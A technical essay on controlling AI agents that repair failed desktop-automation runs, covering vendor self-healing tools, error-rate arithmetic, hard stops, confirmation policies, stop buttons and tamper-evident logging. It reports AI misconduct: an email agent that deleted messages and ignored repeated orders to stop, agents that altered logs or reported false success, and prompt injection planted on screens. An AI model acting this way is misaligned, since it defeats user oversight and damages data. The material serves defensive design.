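Closing a pop-up because it belongs to the application is the most doubtful of these repairs, since a window's owner reveals little about what closing it will do. The overwrite message and an in-program survey both belong to the accounts program, but dismissing the overwrite message would probably cancel the Save. The invoice would then be missing from the accounts unless a later step detected the failure.

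The Healing Agent can also apply several repairs in one recovery. UiPath's *What is Healing Agent?* gives the example of closing an overlay, adjusting a selector and then waiting for the page. Each repair may be reasonable, but the recovery is low-risk only if all of its repairs are.

To reduce wrong choices, the Healing Agent has each strategy propose a selector, and the selector with the most votes becomes eligible for use, according to UiPath's *Frequently asked questions*. Voting helps if the strategies make different mistakes. But a strategy that compares spelling and another that compares meaning may both select "Contact name" instead of the correct box, now labelled "Vendor", in which case the second vote adds little protection. UiPath says that voting minimises the risk of a wrong choice but gives no error rate.

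The other safeguard is the separate switch for applying repairs. According to UiPath's *Setup*, when self-healing is off, the product produces a debug file and limited recommendations, which a developer can open, review and apply. If the Healing Agent only makes recommendations for its first few months, the developer can count how often they would have been right, with no risk to the accounts.

According to UiPath's *Settings for Robot policies*, administrators can use wildcards in their lists of applications and web addresses, and the allowed list takes precedence over the forbidden one if both exist. Pop-ups have only a forbidden list, which the administrator writes in ordinary language, for example "Suspicious Activity Detected". A model compares each pop-up with these descriptions. If the call to the model fails, the Healing Agent closes no pop-ups, which is the right response to such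 a failure.

A permitted list is safer than a forbidden list because it lets the Healing Agent close only the pop-ups that somebody has examined. With a forbidden list, the agent may close any of the application's pop-ups that nobody thought to describe. In the invoice run, an administrator who forgot to forbid the overwrite message would discover the omission only through errors in the accounts.

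The Healing Agent's restrictions only block the forbidden repair and write a message to the log. They do not stop the run, unlike UiPath's separate rules for scripts, which raise an error and stop execution when a script touches a forbidden application. If the pop-up still covers Save, the script's click will normally fail and stop the run. If the pop-up covers nothing the script needs, the run continues with the warning open.

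The restrictions require version 25.10 of UiPath's interface-automation package, but the setup instructions for runs that an employee starts and watches require only version 25.2.1 or later. A project on a version between the two can therefore apparently heal without the restrictions. According to UiPath's *Known limitations*, the Healing Agent cannot detect dialogs in applications that it reaches through remote-desktop products such as Citrix. It can repair selectors in those applications, but the survey would stop the run.

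### What Power Automate's self-healing may repair

Microsoft has chosen a much narrower scope for self-healing in Power Automate. According to *Self-healing (preview)*, when an action fails, the software first repeats it unchanged under the retry policy. If that fails, self-healing looks for the missing element. The software then applies any rules that the developer has written, such as setting a variable or running another part of the automation. Finally, the run either continues regardless or ends with an error.

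Power Automate's self-healing first collects the stored screenshot of the missing element, the title of the window that contained it and an image of the whole desktop. In the version documented in May 2026, two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, use these to pick the most likely element. Power Automate then builds a new selector for it. If this succeeds, the run continues.

According to the documentation, the feature handles only "Element not found" errors, on actions that involve a single element, such as clicking a button or ticking a box. The developer has to switch it on for each action. Limiting it to these errors helps prevent duplicate actions. If the software cannot find the Save button, it has not clicked it, so clicking the right button during recovery cannot save the invoice twice. If a timeout occurs after Save is clicked, the invoice may already have been saved,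 and clicking again could save it twice.

But very different problems can cause an "Element not found" error. The "Name" box may be missing because an update renamed it, or because the session expired and the program is showing a login page, where the closest match might be "User name". A model given the window's title and a screenshot should usually notice the difference. If it does not, the script types a supplier's name into the login form, which is harmless, or goes on to enter an account number there, which is riskier.

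Microsoft warns that self-healing might pick an unintended element, and an early bug shows how this could happen for reasons unrelated to the model's judgment. On computers with several monitors, the software always captured the main screen, even if the relevant window was on another one, so the model had to choose from the wrong picture. Microsoft's release notes for the April 2026 build of *Power Automate for desktop* report a fix.

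The same build extended self-healing to windows that the software cannot find, so the restriction in the documentation is out of date. The feature still seems to be in preview. Collab365 Spaces' *Power Automate desktop flows can now try to fix missing UI elements* describes it as a preview that covers both kinds of error, and advises developers to use it on only a few steps and to keep a failure alert. Adaptiva's *Power Automate for desktop Version 2.72.00183.26250* does not list a general release among the September build's new features.

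Microsoft's *Power Automate* (2026) describes a second, newer tool, a repair agent planned for public preview in July 2026. It tests selectors while a developer is debugging and suggests corrections for the developer to apply. The agent cannot fix a failure during an overnight run, but it could fix a renamed field before the run starts if the developer tests the script after each update.

Oracle's software robots use a similar self-healing method and have a similar weakness. Oracle's *AI-Assisted Self-Healing Robots* lists as a known issue that the AI can select the wrong element when several similar ones match. Oracle's remedy is to read the logs and refine the selector, which happens only after the robot has clicked the wrong element.

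Oracle also stores each repair. Oracle's *Address UI Changes Automatically with AI-Assisted Self-Heal* describes a robot that encounters a Submit button that an update has renamed Login. The robot finds the button with the AI's help and uses the stored correction the next time. This saves time and makes the robot's behaviour consistent, but one wrong repair can recur on every later invoice.

### How often a recovery may go wrong

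None of these products can promise that a repair is right, so the developer has to decide how much error is acceptable. The answer depends on what a stop costs. Let *p* be the chance that a recovery goes wrong, *E* the cost of the resulting error and *S* the cost of stopping. Recovery is worthwhile only if

$$p \times E < S, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{S}{E}$$

Suppose a stop costs $5, which is about ten minutes of an employee's time. If a wrong recovery leaves an entry that takes $50 of work to find and correct, the agent can be wrong up to 10% of the time before recovering costs more than stopping. If a wrong recovery sends $5,000 to the wrong account, the limit is 0.1%. An agent with a 1% error rate is therefore reliable enough for the first job, but its error rate is ten times the limit for the second.

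The rule covers only recoveries that work or go wrong, but some will exhaust their budget and stop, and the company will still pay for the stop. If half of all recoveries end this way, the tolerable error rate in the $50 case falls from 10% to 5%. The rule also leaves out the cost of running the agent, which is usually small next to an employee's time. Finally, it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000 as equal to a certain loss of $5, which is reasonable if the company can absorb the loss but not if the error could ruin it.

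A less obvious assumption is that each recovery is a separate decision. With the renamed field, a single choice may affect 370 invoices. If the software stores the wrong box and each resulting entry costs $50 to correct, the total is $18,500. Alternatively, the run could stop once and a developer could fix the selector in the morning. Even if the stop and the delay together cost $50, recovery is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong less than 0.27% of the time. Calculating for each invoice separately, with a $5 stop, would have put that limit at 10%.

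These figures are estimates, and the harm from an error, *E*, is usually the harder one to estimate because the worst cases may never have happened. Using a high figure for *E* is safer than using an average one. A developer who cannot set an upper limit on the damage has no basis for allowing recovery.

### How many clean recoveries are enough

A limit of 0.1% is useful only if somebody can show that the agent meets it. A few good nights are not enough. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* recoveries in a row without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The developer wants *n* to be large enough that a clean record would be unlikely if the agent were at the limit or worse. With "unlikely" set at 5%, the equation is

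$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The agent needs about 30 recoveries without an error to support a limit of 10% at 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%. Here, 95% confidence means that an agent with an error rate at or above the limit would produce such a clean record no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

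With the cap of ten recoveries a night, 30 recoveries take at least three nights and 3,000 take at least 300 nights. One error raises the requirement of 3,000 to roughly 4,700. Tests in a copy of the accounts program are faster. A period in which the agent only recommends repairs also supplies evidence, but only about its choice of element, not the steps that follow.

The calculation depends on conditions that real tests may not meet:

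- The recoveries are independent and have the same chance of error. Closing an identical survey 3,000 times on an identical screen comes closer to one test than to 3,000.
- The tests resemble the real work, including slow pages, half-loaded windows and unusual screen sizes.
- The developer finds every error. An agent that puts the name in the wrong box and reports success adds to the clean record unless someone compares the stored invoices with the originals.
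- Neither the agent nor the program changes. When a vendor replaces the model or redesigns the form, the old record says little about the new combination, and the count should start again.

The last condition is hard to meet when a product's vendor chooses the models, because few vendors leave a model in place for three hundred nights.

Testing becomes impractical for still larger losses. If an error could cost $500,000 and a stop still costs $5, the error rate limit is 0.001%, and the agent needs about 300,000 clean recoveries to show it meets that limit. At ten a night, that would take more than 80 years. The developer should forbid recovery for such actions instead of trying to measure its error rate.

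### Why rare dangers are hard to detect

A developer might try to avoid a list by having a model judge each pop-up as it appears. The model would stop the run for sensitive pop-ups, where a wrong click could be hard to reverse, and let the agent close the rest. UiPath's forbidden list relies on a similar judgment, since a model decides whether a pop-up fits a description.

Suppose that 10,000 pop-ups appear over a year across all of a company's runs, and 100 of them are sensitive. The detector catches 95% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

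| | Run stops | Agent acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

About two in three of the detector's stops are needless, even though it stops for 95% of sensitive pop-ups and only 2% of harmless ones, because harmless pop-ups are far more common. This is the base-rate problem, in which an alarm's reliability depends on how common the danger is as well as how good the detector is.

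Staff will probably complain first about the 198 needless stops, because they are more visible than the missed pop-ups. At $5 each, the needless stops cost $990, while the five missed pop-ups cost $25,000 if each leads to a $5,000 error. A more cautious detector that caught 99% of sensitive pop-ups and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would cause 990 needless stops and miss only one sensitive pop-up. The total cost of errors and stops, including correct stops, would fall from $26,465 to $10,445, even though the detector would seem much worse to the staff who handle its alarms.

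The first detector just meets the limit for a $5,000 error. Of the 9,707 pop-ups the agent acts on, five are sensitive, which is about 0.05% against a limit of 0.1%. That leaves little room for the agent's other mistakes. The rate also depends on the share of pop-ups that are sensitive, which can change. If 300 of the 10,000 were sensitive, the same detector would miss 15, and the rate would rise to about 0.16%, above the limit.

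A permitted list avoids much of this difficulty because the controller only has to recognise the survey, rather than every possible sensitive pop-up, and it stops the run when anything unfamiliar appears. It could still mistake a sensitive window for the survey if the window matches the survey's signature. For example, a software company might use the same pop-up frame and title for a survey in March and new contract terms in April. The signature should therefore include the text and buttons as well as the title, even though the run will then stop whenever someone rewords the survey.

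## Sensitive states and hard stops

The permitted list determines whether an agent may start a recovery, but it doesn't cover what appears afterwards, such as a login page behind the survey, so the controller must also check for sensitive states at every step. A sensitive state is one in which the next action could commit, disclose, delete or authorise something that is hard to reverse. The right response is a hard stop, a halt that software outside the model enforces and the agent cannot waive.

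Whether a state is sensitive depends on the screen, the pending action and the context together. Clicking OK under "Backup finished" closes a notice, but under "Invoice number already exists. Overwrite?" it replaces a record. Clicking Cancel on the second message leaves the stored invoice unchanged. Context matters even when the screen and the action are the same. Clicking Save on a new invoice is a normal step in the script, but clicking it again after a timeout may enter the invoice twice.

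A rule based only on the screen would stop the invoice run 400 times a night, because every click on Save commits a record. The developer has approved that click for the script but not for the agent, so the controller should block it only when the agent proposes it.

### The main kinds

| Kind | Example in the invoice run | Why it is costly to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and identity checks | The session expires and the program asks for a password or a code from a phone | Whoever runs the page gets the password, and repeated wrong attempts may lock the account |
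| Payments | A "Save and pay" button appears next to Save | The bank may be unable to recall the money |
| Deletion and overwriting | The message about a duplicate invoice number | The old record may survive only in a backup |
| Security warnings | The browser reports an invalid certificate | The warning may be the only sign that the site is an imitation |
| Sending data out | An error window offers to send the vendor a report with a screenshot of the form | The recipient keeps a copy |
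| Accepting terms | New contract terms appear after an update | Acceptance may bind the company |
| Changes to permissions or bank details | "Update the supplier's record with these bank details?" | Every later payment goes to the new account until somebody notices |

Some sensitive states look trivial on the screen. The error report is a small window with a Send button, and an agent trying to return to the form has little reason to choose "Don't send". The question about the supplier's record looks like a routine confirmation, but wrongly answering Yes does more damage than one bad invoice.

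A cookie banner is harder to classify than the survey because clicking "Accept all" gives consent on the company's behalf, even though the banner covers the page in the same way and most people dismiss it without reading. Google, whose Gemini models can also operate a computer, has a built-in safety policy that requires the user to take over for cookie banners. Anthropic has listed accepting cookies among the tasks that a human should confirm. A developer whose agent meets the same banner every night could let it click only "Reject all" in that window, or choose the setting once by hand and keep the browser profile.

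### Three ways to detect them

Fixed rules match words, window titles and web addresses. For example, the controller might stop whenever a window contains "overwrite", "password" or "pay". Such a rule takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and is easy to test. But it misses a prompt such as "Replace the existing entry?", and an update that changes the wording can disable the rule without causing an error.

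A controller can often detect sensitive states more reliably from an application's structure than from its wording. Web pages normally mark password boxes so that the browser hides the characters, and desktop accessibility information usually includes the same mark, which the controller can detect in any language. The operating system can also report which program owns a window, so the controller can distinguish a Windows security prompt from a message from the accounts program. But the controller can't tell from this information what clicking OK will do to the accounts.

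A model can classify a window that no rule covers, and it can take into account what the run was doing. It could recognise "Replace the existing entry?" as an overwrite, or flag an account number field in a survey as unusual. But its answers can vary between attempts, and text on the screen can influence them.

These methods work best together, provided that each can stop the run and none can cancel another's stop. Suppose that the rules miss 20% of sensitive windows and the model misses 5%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. The real figure will probably be higher because some windows are difficult for both. For example, a message drawn as a picture in tiny type has no text for the rules to match and is hard for the model to read. If the model could overrule the rules, the combination could miss sensitive windows that the rules alone would catch.

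### Stopping on anything unfamiliar

All three methods look for signs of danger, so, like a forbidden list, they can miss dangers that nobody anticipated. It is safer to use a permitted list again, this time of the screens that a recovery should produce, and to stop the recovery on any other screen, even one that looks harmless. In the survey example, the list has only two screens: the form with the survey in front, and the form without it.

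Most unfamiliar windows are harmless, so stopping at every one ends many runs unnecessarily. Suppose 20 appear in a year, of which 19 are tips or notices and one is sensitive. If each stop ends the night's run and rearranging the next morning's work costs $200, stopping every time costs $4,000 a year. An agent that closed the 19 harmless windows correctly but made a $5,000 error on the sensitive one would cost only $1,000 more. On these figures the case for stopping is fairly weak, and with 30 unfamiliar windows and still only one error, stopping would cost $6,000, more than the error itself.

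However, the developer doesn't know in advance that the figure is one in 20. Acting is better than stopping here only if fewer than 4% of unfamiliar windows lead to such an error. By the rule of three, about 75 cases without an error would support a rate below 4%, but unfamiliar windows differ too much for the last 75 to be good evidence about the next.

It is better to make each stop cheaper than to have fewer stops. If the controller can return to a blank form through steps the developer has tested, it can set aside the affected invoice and continue with the rest. At $5 for each invoice set aside, 20 stops a year would cost $100 instead of $4,000. If a window still blocks the form, the run has to end. Updates often introduce new windows, so a developer can also enter a few test invoices during the afternoon after each update, while somebody is there to look at whatever appears.

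### Between the check and the click

The screen can change while a model is preparing its reply. Suppose a survey appears while an agent is entering an invoice, and the agent receives a screenshot and proposes a click on "No thanks". Before the reply arrives, the survey closes by itself and an update window opens with "Restart now" at the same point. The click was right for the screenshot, but it now restarts the program and discards the half-entered invoice.

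The screen can change between the controller's check and the agent's click, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Waiting for a person's approval makes this worse because it lengthens the gap from seconds to minutes or hours. The controller therefore has to run its check on the current screen immediately before the click, even if it has already run the same check on the proposal.

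Sample code in OpenAI's computer-use guide checks the target of a click twice. The sample lets a model open one panel on a page about a parcel. When the model proposes a click, the code finds the panel heading's current position and accepts only a plain left click inside the heading's borders. It looks up the position again right before clicking and raises an error if the point is no longer inside. Neither lookup detects whether something covers the heading. That makes no difference on the sample's fixed page, but in the invoice run the controller should also check which control is on top at that point.

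The screen can still change in the very short gap between any such check and the click. The controller can remove most of this danger by targeting the button itself instead of a point on the screen. It sends the operating system a command to press "No thanks" in the survey window, and if that window has closed, the command fails instead of pressing "Restart now". For changes to stored records, the accounts program can do its own check. Many systems give each record a version number and reject a change that refers to an old version.

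A model can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and the Enter key, all planned from a single screenshot. It has therefore planned the last action for a screen it has not seen. Because one reply can complete a whole multistep operation, Anthropic advises developers who require human confirmation for consequential actions to ask for it before each action in the group. Anthropic's documentation also tells developers to stop at the first failure and report to the model which actions did not run. For a recovery of at most five steps, switching grouping off is simpler, and Anthropic's interface allows this.

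The problem is greater when the model writes code instead of proposing clicks, because a single script can perform many actions and a check on the whole script runs before any of them. OpenAI now recommends having GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, write code, and therefore tells developers to enforce permissions inside the functions that the script calls. This works only if the script cannot control the mouse any other way.

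### Text on the screen is not permission

Attackers can plant a prompt injection in a web page, an email or the notes field of a supplier's invoice, and can make it look like a message from the user or the system. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that any screenshot or page could contain hostile instructions, including hidden text and deceptive buttons. Under OpenAI's guidance, instructions on the screen never count as the user's permission, even if they look urgent or claim to override a policy.

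Some vendors scan for malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads. Anthropic automatically checks what its computer-use tool returns and, if it finds a suspected attack, prompts the model to consider whether the instruction came from the user. Google can scan screenshots and block execution, but the developer has to turn this on. These scanners can miss attacks, and Anthropic still advises developers to keep the model away from sensitive data and actions.

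A hard stop is less exposed because it doesn't act on instructions. If a window contains text saying that the finance director has approved the overwrite, a rule that blocks any click on Yes still applies. An attacker can try to imitate the survey so that the controller mistakes a dangerous window for a permitted one. Including the owning program in a window's signature makes this harder, because a web page can copy the survey's wording but can't easily make its window belong to the accounts program.

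### How current products ask for confirmation

Vendors of computer-use models recommend asking a person before consequential actions, but they draw the lines in different places. OpenAI sorts actions into those that the user must perform, those that need confirmation at the time, and those that the user can approve in the original request. Google offers seven built-in policies and a set of sample instructions that developers can give the model:

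| Action | OpenAI's guidance | Google's sample instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Approval in the original request can be enough | Ask first |
| Payment | Ask immediately before | Fill in the details, then ask before the final click |
| Sending a message | Ask immediately before | Write the message, then ask before sending |
| Solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to exclude robots | Ask immediately before | Never solve one; ask the user |
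| Bypassing a browser's security warning | The user must take over | Not listed |
| Changing a password | The user must take the final step | Not listed |

OpenAI and Google also differ on typing. OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so the agent must get confirmation first unless the user has already approved that specific use. In Google's payment example, the model enters the recipient's details and the amount and stops only before clicking "Send". This interrupts the user less, but some web pages transmit typed text before anyone clicks a button, for instance to suggest an address or store a draft. OpenAI's rule is therefore safer on outside websites. In the company's own accounts program, typing a supplier's account number discloses it to nobody new, so the important step to confirm is saving.

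One item on OpenAI's list, letting the user approve "are you sure?" warnings in advance, would be dangerous in the invoice run. The overwrite message is one of these warnings, so a general approval at the start of the night would cover it along with every harmless one. Advance approval may be reasonable for someone who is watching an agent tidy a folder.

When a Gemini model proposes an action, Google's safety system can attach a decision that the action needs confirmation or is blocked. The developer's program has to enforce that decision. Google's basic sample code carries out actions without checking for this decision, so the decisions have no effect in an agent built from that sample alone. A separate code sample later in the documentation adds the check. Developers can also disable individual policies, although the model may still ask for confirmation.

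OpenAI's interface can similarly attach pending safety checks to an action, and its parcel sample stops when one appears. But Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a starter kit from a company that hosts browsers for agents, acknowledges these checks automatically unless the developer turns that off. This keeps an unattended program from hanging but removes the protection the checks were meant to give. An overnight run should treat a request for confirmation as a stop.

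Products for individual users combine fixed exclusions with the model's judgement. According to OpenAI, the agent in its Codex app on the Mac needs the user's approval for each application and cannot log in as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts. It "may also ask" before sensitive actions. Application approvals go to the user even when a second model reviews other requests, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In the side panel of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, the model by default screens its own actions and pauses when it judges that one needs approval. Users can choose to approve every action instead.

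In Microsoft Copilot Studio, an agent that needs information or confirmation can email a request to a human reviewer. Microsoft warns that probabilistic model behaviour triggers these requests, so the agent may fail to ask when a person would want a pause, or ask when there is no need. It tells developers that the requests are not a safety fail-safe and do not enforce a company's own rules, and that the tool is not intended for financial transactions. Microsoft's evaluations found that the feature generally works as expected, but the company publishes no rate of missed requests.

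The agent's request can also be unsafe. Microsoft warns that the agent may ask for information it should not have, and that the company's systems may store the reply where other authorised users can read it. If the invoice run's session expires and the agent emails somebody for the password, that person should refuse and log in directly.

If nobody replies, the run stays paused and stops automatically at the time given in the email. This is the right default for an unattended job, because silence doesn't count as consent. But if the agent doesn't recognise the overwrite message as a reason to ask, it won't send a request, and the run will neither pause nor time out.

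### A stop that does not need the agent's cooperation

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an AI agent access to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to a user's accounts and computer. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to, but it began deleting messages.

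Software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and a description of her screenshot on his blog. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a note about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later told the agent it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

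Yue thinks this happened because the inbox was too large. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software shortens a long conversation by summarising it, a step called compaction. She believes her instruction to wait was lost in the summary. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, where there was presumably nothing to summarise. Her explanation fits how compaction works. As with the freeze at Replit, the limit existed only as a written instruction.

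Yue's three orders to stop had no effect, which compaction doesn't explain. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw's fixed stop command is the single word "stop". All her messages contained other words, so the software probably treated them as ordinary conversation. A later test version added "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, so the connection is a guess. The phrases they list don't include "Stop don't do anything", and the software still recognizes a stop phrase only when it is the whole message.

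A longer list of stop phrases helps, but a frightened user may type something that isn't on it. The stop should therefore be a button outside the conversation that makes the controller block every further action. It should be available on the device where the user receives the alarm, which in Yue's case was a phone. As a backup, an administrator can withdraw the agent's access to the account, which works even if a process is still running on a forgotten machine.

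Yue's agent issued commands directly to the computer instead of clicking through a screen. An agent in a recovery mode can only propose clicks, so the controller can stop it by not carrying out the next one. If the controller crashes, no clicks happen. This holds only if the agent has no other route to the machine, such as a command line that a developer left open. The developer should test the stop button in the middle of a trial recovery to confirm that it works while the agent is active.

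Clicks have another advantage here because each one does a limited amount. A single command may cover thousands of messages, and stopping the agent cannot recall it once the mail server has received it.

### Pause, abort and roll back

Killing the processes ended the deletions in Yue's inbox, but it did not bring back what was gone. Three operations that people loosely call "stopping" have different effects:

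- A pause sends no further actions but keeps the session and the form open, so that the run can continue later.
- An abort ends the run and gives up the session.
- A rollback returns the data to an earlier state.

Aborting a half-filled invoice form does little harm if the program has stored nothing, because the entry disappears with the session and the invoice goes back in the queue. Aborting is riskier if the form has two pages and the program stores the first when the script clicks Next. The first page holds the supplier, number, date and amount, and the second holds the bank details. If the run halts between the two pages, the accounts contain an invoice without bank details. If the program then fills the gap with the account in the supplier's record, and an automatic payment job starts at six in the morning, the company may pay an account that the supplier has closed. The following night,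 the script tries to enter the invoice again and gets the message about a duplicate number.

Pausing at that point can also cause problems. An open form may lock the record, so a colleague who arrives early cannot correct it. The session may expire long before anyone answers. Somebody may also enter the invoice by hand before the run resumes. Copilot Studio resumes a run from the step where it paused. When the invoice run resumes, the controller should first check the screen and search for the record again, as if it were entering the state for the first time.

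Rollback is often unavailable. A program can discard an unsaved form, but once it has saved an invoice, undoing the entry means deleting or cancelling a record. That is itself a sensitive action and may require permissions that the run's account rightly lacks. A sent email or a completed payment can only be corrected, for example with an apology or a request for the money back. The agent should take no part in rollbacks or corrections, because a wrong rollback can destroy a good record.

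### A resting state for each step

Engineers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty. SAE International's J3016 standard, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Braking alone may not be enough, because a car stopped in the fast lane endangers the traffic behind it. A Level 3 system can ask a driver to take over, but a Level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition without help. An agent running overnight with nobody watching is in a similar position to the Level 4 system.

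Moving to a safer state requires further action, which can go wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's own investigation, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over would have been sensible after a side impact.

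Software is more forgiving than traffic in one respect, because a frozen accounts program usually does no harm for several minutes. So if the controller doesn't recognise the state, it should do nothing more. If it does recognise the state, it can run a short clean-up that the developer has scripted and tested, before the run enters STOP:

| Where the run halts | Resting state | How the run reaches it |
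|---|---|---|
| First page half full, nothing stored | Form closed, invoice back in the queue | The script clicks Cancel and checks that no record exists |
| First page stored, bank details missing | Invoice marked "on hold" | The script sets the mark, if the form is still accessible |
| Save clicked, no confirmation | Screen left as it is | The controller freezes the session, and a person searches for the record |
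| Unfamiliar window | Screen left as it is | The controller freezes the session |

The second row is the weak one, because whatever stopped the run may also be blocking the form. If the accounts program allows it, the script can instead create every invoice on hold and release it as the last step, after all the checks have passed. If the run halts before the release, even from a power cut, the payment job will skip the invoice. How often real agents leave records in an acceptable state after a failed recovery has to be measured.

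## What the log must record

An employee who opens a stopped invoice run in the morning has to work out from records what happened overnight. The accounts program may keep its own change history, but the script and the agent share a user account, so that history doesn't show which of them clicked Save. The controller can record which of them proposed the click, because every action goes through it.

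Someone who wasn't there should be able to learn from the log what the agent saw, what it did, which rule allowed it, what changed, and who could have stopped it.

The log must include the screenshot that the model received to show what the agent saw, even if a sharper one exists. If the model misread an amount because shrinking the screenshot blurred it, a full-size copy would not show the cause.

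The log needs two fields for each step, one for the action the model proposed and one for the action the controller carried out, because the controller may have blocked the proposal. Both fields should name the button or other control as well as the point on the screen, since "Left click at 512, 742" means little once an update has moved the buttons.

The rule field holds the matching entry on the permitted list, the version of the list and the remaining budget. Without the list's version, a developer who reads the log a month later can't tell whether the controller broke the rule or somebody has since changed it. The log must also record the versions of the model and the accounts program, because a new version of either restarts the count of clean recoveries.

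To show what changed, the log should record the form's contents before and after, and the result of searching the program's stored records.

Finally, the log should record who was on duty, whether an alert reached them and how they could have stopped the run. If nobody was on duty overnight, the log should record that too. Then, if an error repeats for six hours, the company will know that it needs a better alarm and won't blame a colleague who never got a message.

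### An entry for the renamed field

Exception (b), the renamed field, is not on the permitted list, so its entry records a stop. Suppose that the developer lets a model suggest a repair but not apply it. The update arrives after invoice 30. The script takes eight steps per invoice, and typing the supplier's name is the second, so the failure is entry 242:

```
ENTRY 242
run            overnight invoices, 13 October 2026
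case           invoice 31 of 400
time           begun 01:12:04, completed 01:12:14

SAW
screen         picture 242, as sent to the model
window         "New invoice", accounts.exe 8.4 (8.3 up to entry 240)

DID
script         type the supplier's name into "Name"
result         no element matches the selector
agent          no action proposed
input sent     none

RULE
list           version 12, no entry for this exception
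decision       stop
budget         0 of 10 recoveries used

CHANGED
form           open, all boxes empty before and after
records        no stored invoice with this supplier and number

COULD STOP IT
on duty        nobody
alert          sent to the accounts team at 01:12:09
stop control   button in the alert

MODEL'S ACCOUNT (unchecked)
model          name and version
suggestion     use the box labelled "Supplier name"
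reason given   "The Name field appears to have been renamed."

INTEGRITY
previous       fingerprint of entry 241
```

The employee can see from "input sent: none" and the search result that closing the form will lose nothing. The new program version points to the likely cause. When somebody opens the alert at 7:48, the controller records that in a new entry without changing this one.

For the survey pop-up, the entries would also list each click the agent proposed, the control at that point, the rule that permitted it and the result of VERIFY.

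### Why the model's account is separate

The log should record the model's account under its own heading because that account can be wrong in the same ways as the model's other output. The agent that entered a false insurance number in the dental records also reported success. If the log had contained only that report, it would not have shown the error.

A model can also give a wrong account without any sign of deception. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, the test prompt had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anyone relying on the model's description of its surroundings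 would have concluded that nothing outside the test was affected, whereas a record of network connections does not depend on what the model believed.

The agent's stated reason for an action is worth keeping in the log. If the agent clicks the wrong button, the reason may show that it mistook a contract for a survey, and the developer can then look for the same confusion elsewhere. But the stated reason is not proof, so the developer has to check it against the screenshot and the action.

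A log can record part of the reason for an agent's action as fact. OpenAI (2026) describes how it logs Codex, its coding agent, inside the company. Ordinary security logs record that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection. The Codex logs can also record what the user asked for, which actions received approval, what each tool returned and which connections the network filter allowed or refused. An investigator can use these records, rather than the agent's own account, to learn whether anybody asked for an action.

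### What makes a log trustworthy

The agent must not be able to change the log. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records and mislabelled a transcript. An agent that can only propose clicks has fewer ways to do this, but it could still open and edit a log stored on the same desktop. The controller should therefore send each entry to another machine, through an account that can add entries but can't edit or delete them.

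A complete log includes the proposals that the controller blocked, the script's own steps and anything a person did during the run. It also has to survive a crash. If the controller writes an entry only after a click on Save, and the computer fails in between, the accounts may contain an invoice that isn't in the log. The controller should write the first half of the entry before the click and the second half afterwards. If it can't write the first half, it shouldn't click. When an entry has no second half, the employee can see from the first half which invoice to search for.

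Timestamps alone don't reliably order log entries, because clocks on different machines disagree. If the accounts server's clock is two minutes behind the controller's, the invoice seems to have been stored before the script clicked Save. Numbering the entries consecutively preserves their order within the controller's log and makes it possible to detect a missing entry. To match its log with the server's, the controller can record the time on both clocks at the start of the run.

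The usual way to make tampering evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text or picture into a short fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different result. The fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\; h_{n-1})$$

Here *H* is the hash function and $h_n$ is the fingerprint of entry *n*. If somebody edits entry 242 the next day, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 243.

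A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every fingerprint from 242 onwards, or by cutting off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The controller should therefore send the latest number and fingerprint every few minutes to a system with a different administrator. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody has altered the entries since the fingerprint was sent, not that the controller recorded the right button in the first place.

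### What Microsoft and UiPath record

According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio records an agent's session as a replay in screenshots and a log with the type, coordinates, time and context of every action. It also lists the websites, applications and stored credentials that the agent used. A summary gives the run's length, the number of actions and how often the agent turned to a human.

Microsoft's list of features includes no field for the rule that allowed each action or for what changed in the application's stored records. The count of escalations is also hard to interpret, because a count of zero may mean that the agent never needed help or that it failed to ask for it.

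A transcript view shows the agent's reasoning messages alongside the screenshots, according to Microsoft's documentation. Readers can easily compare the two, though a hurried reader may read the message and skip the screenshot.

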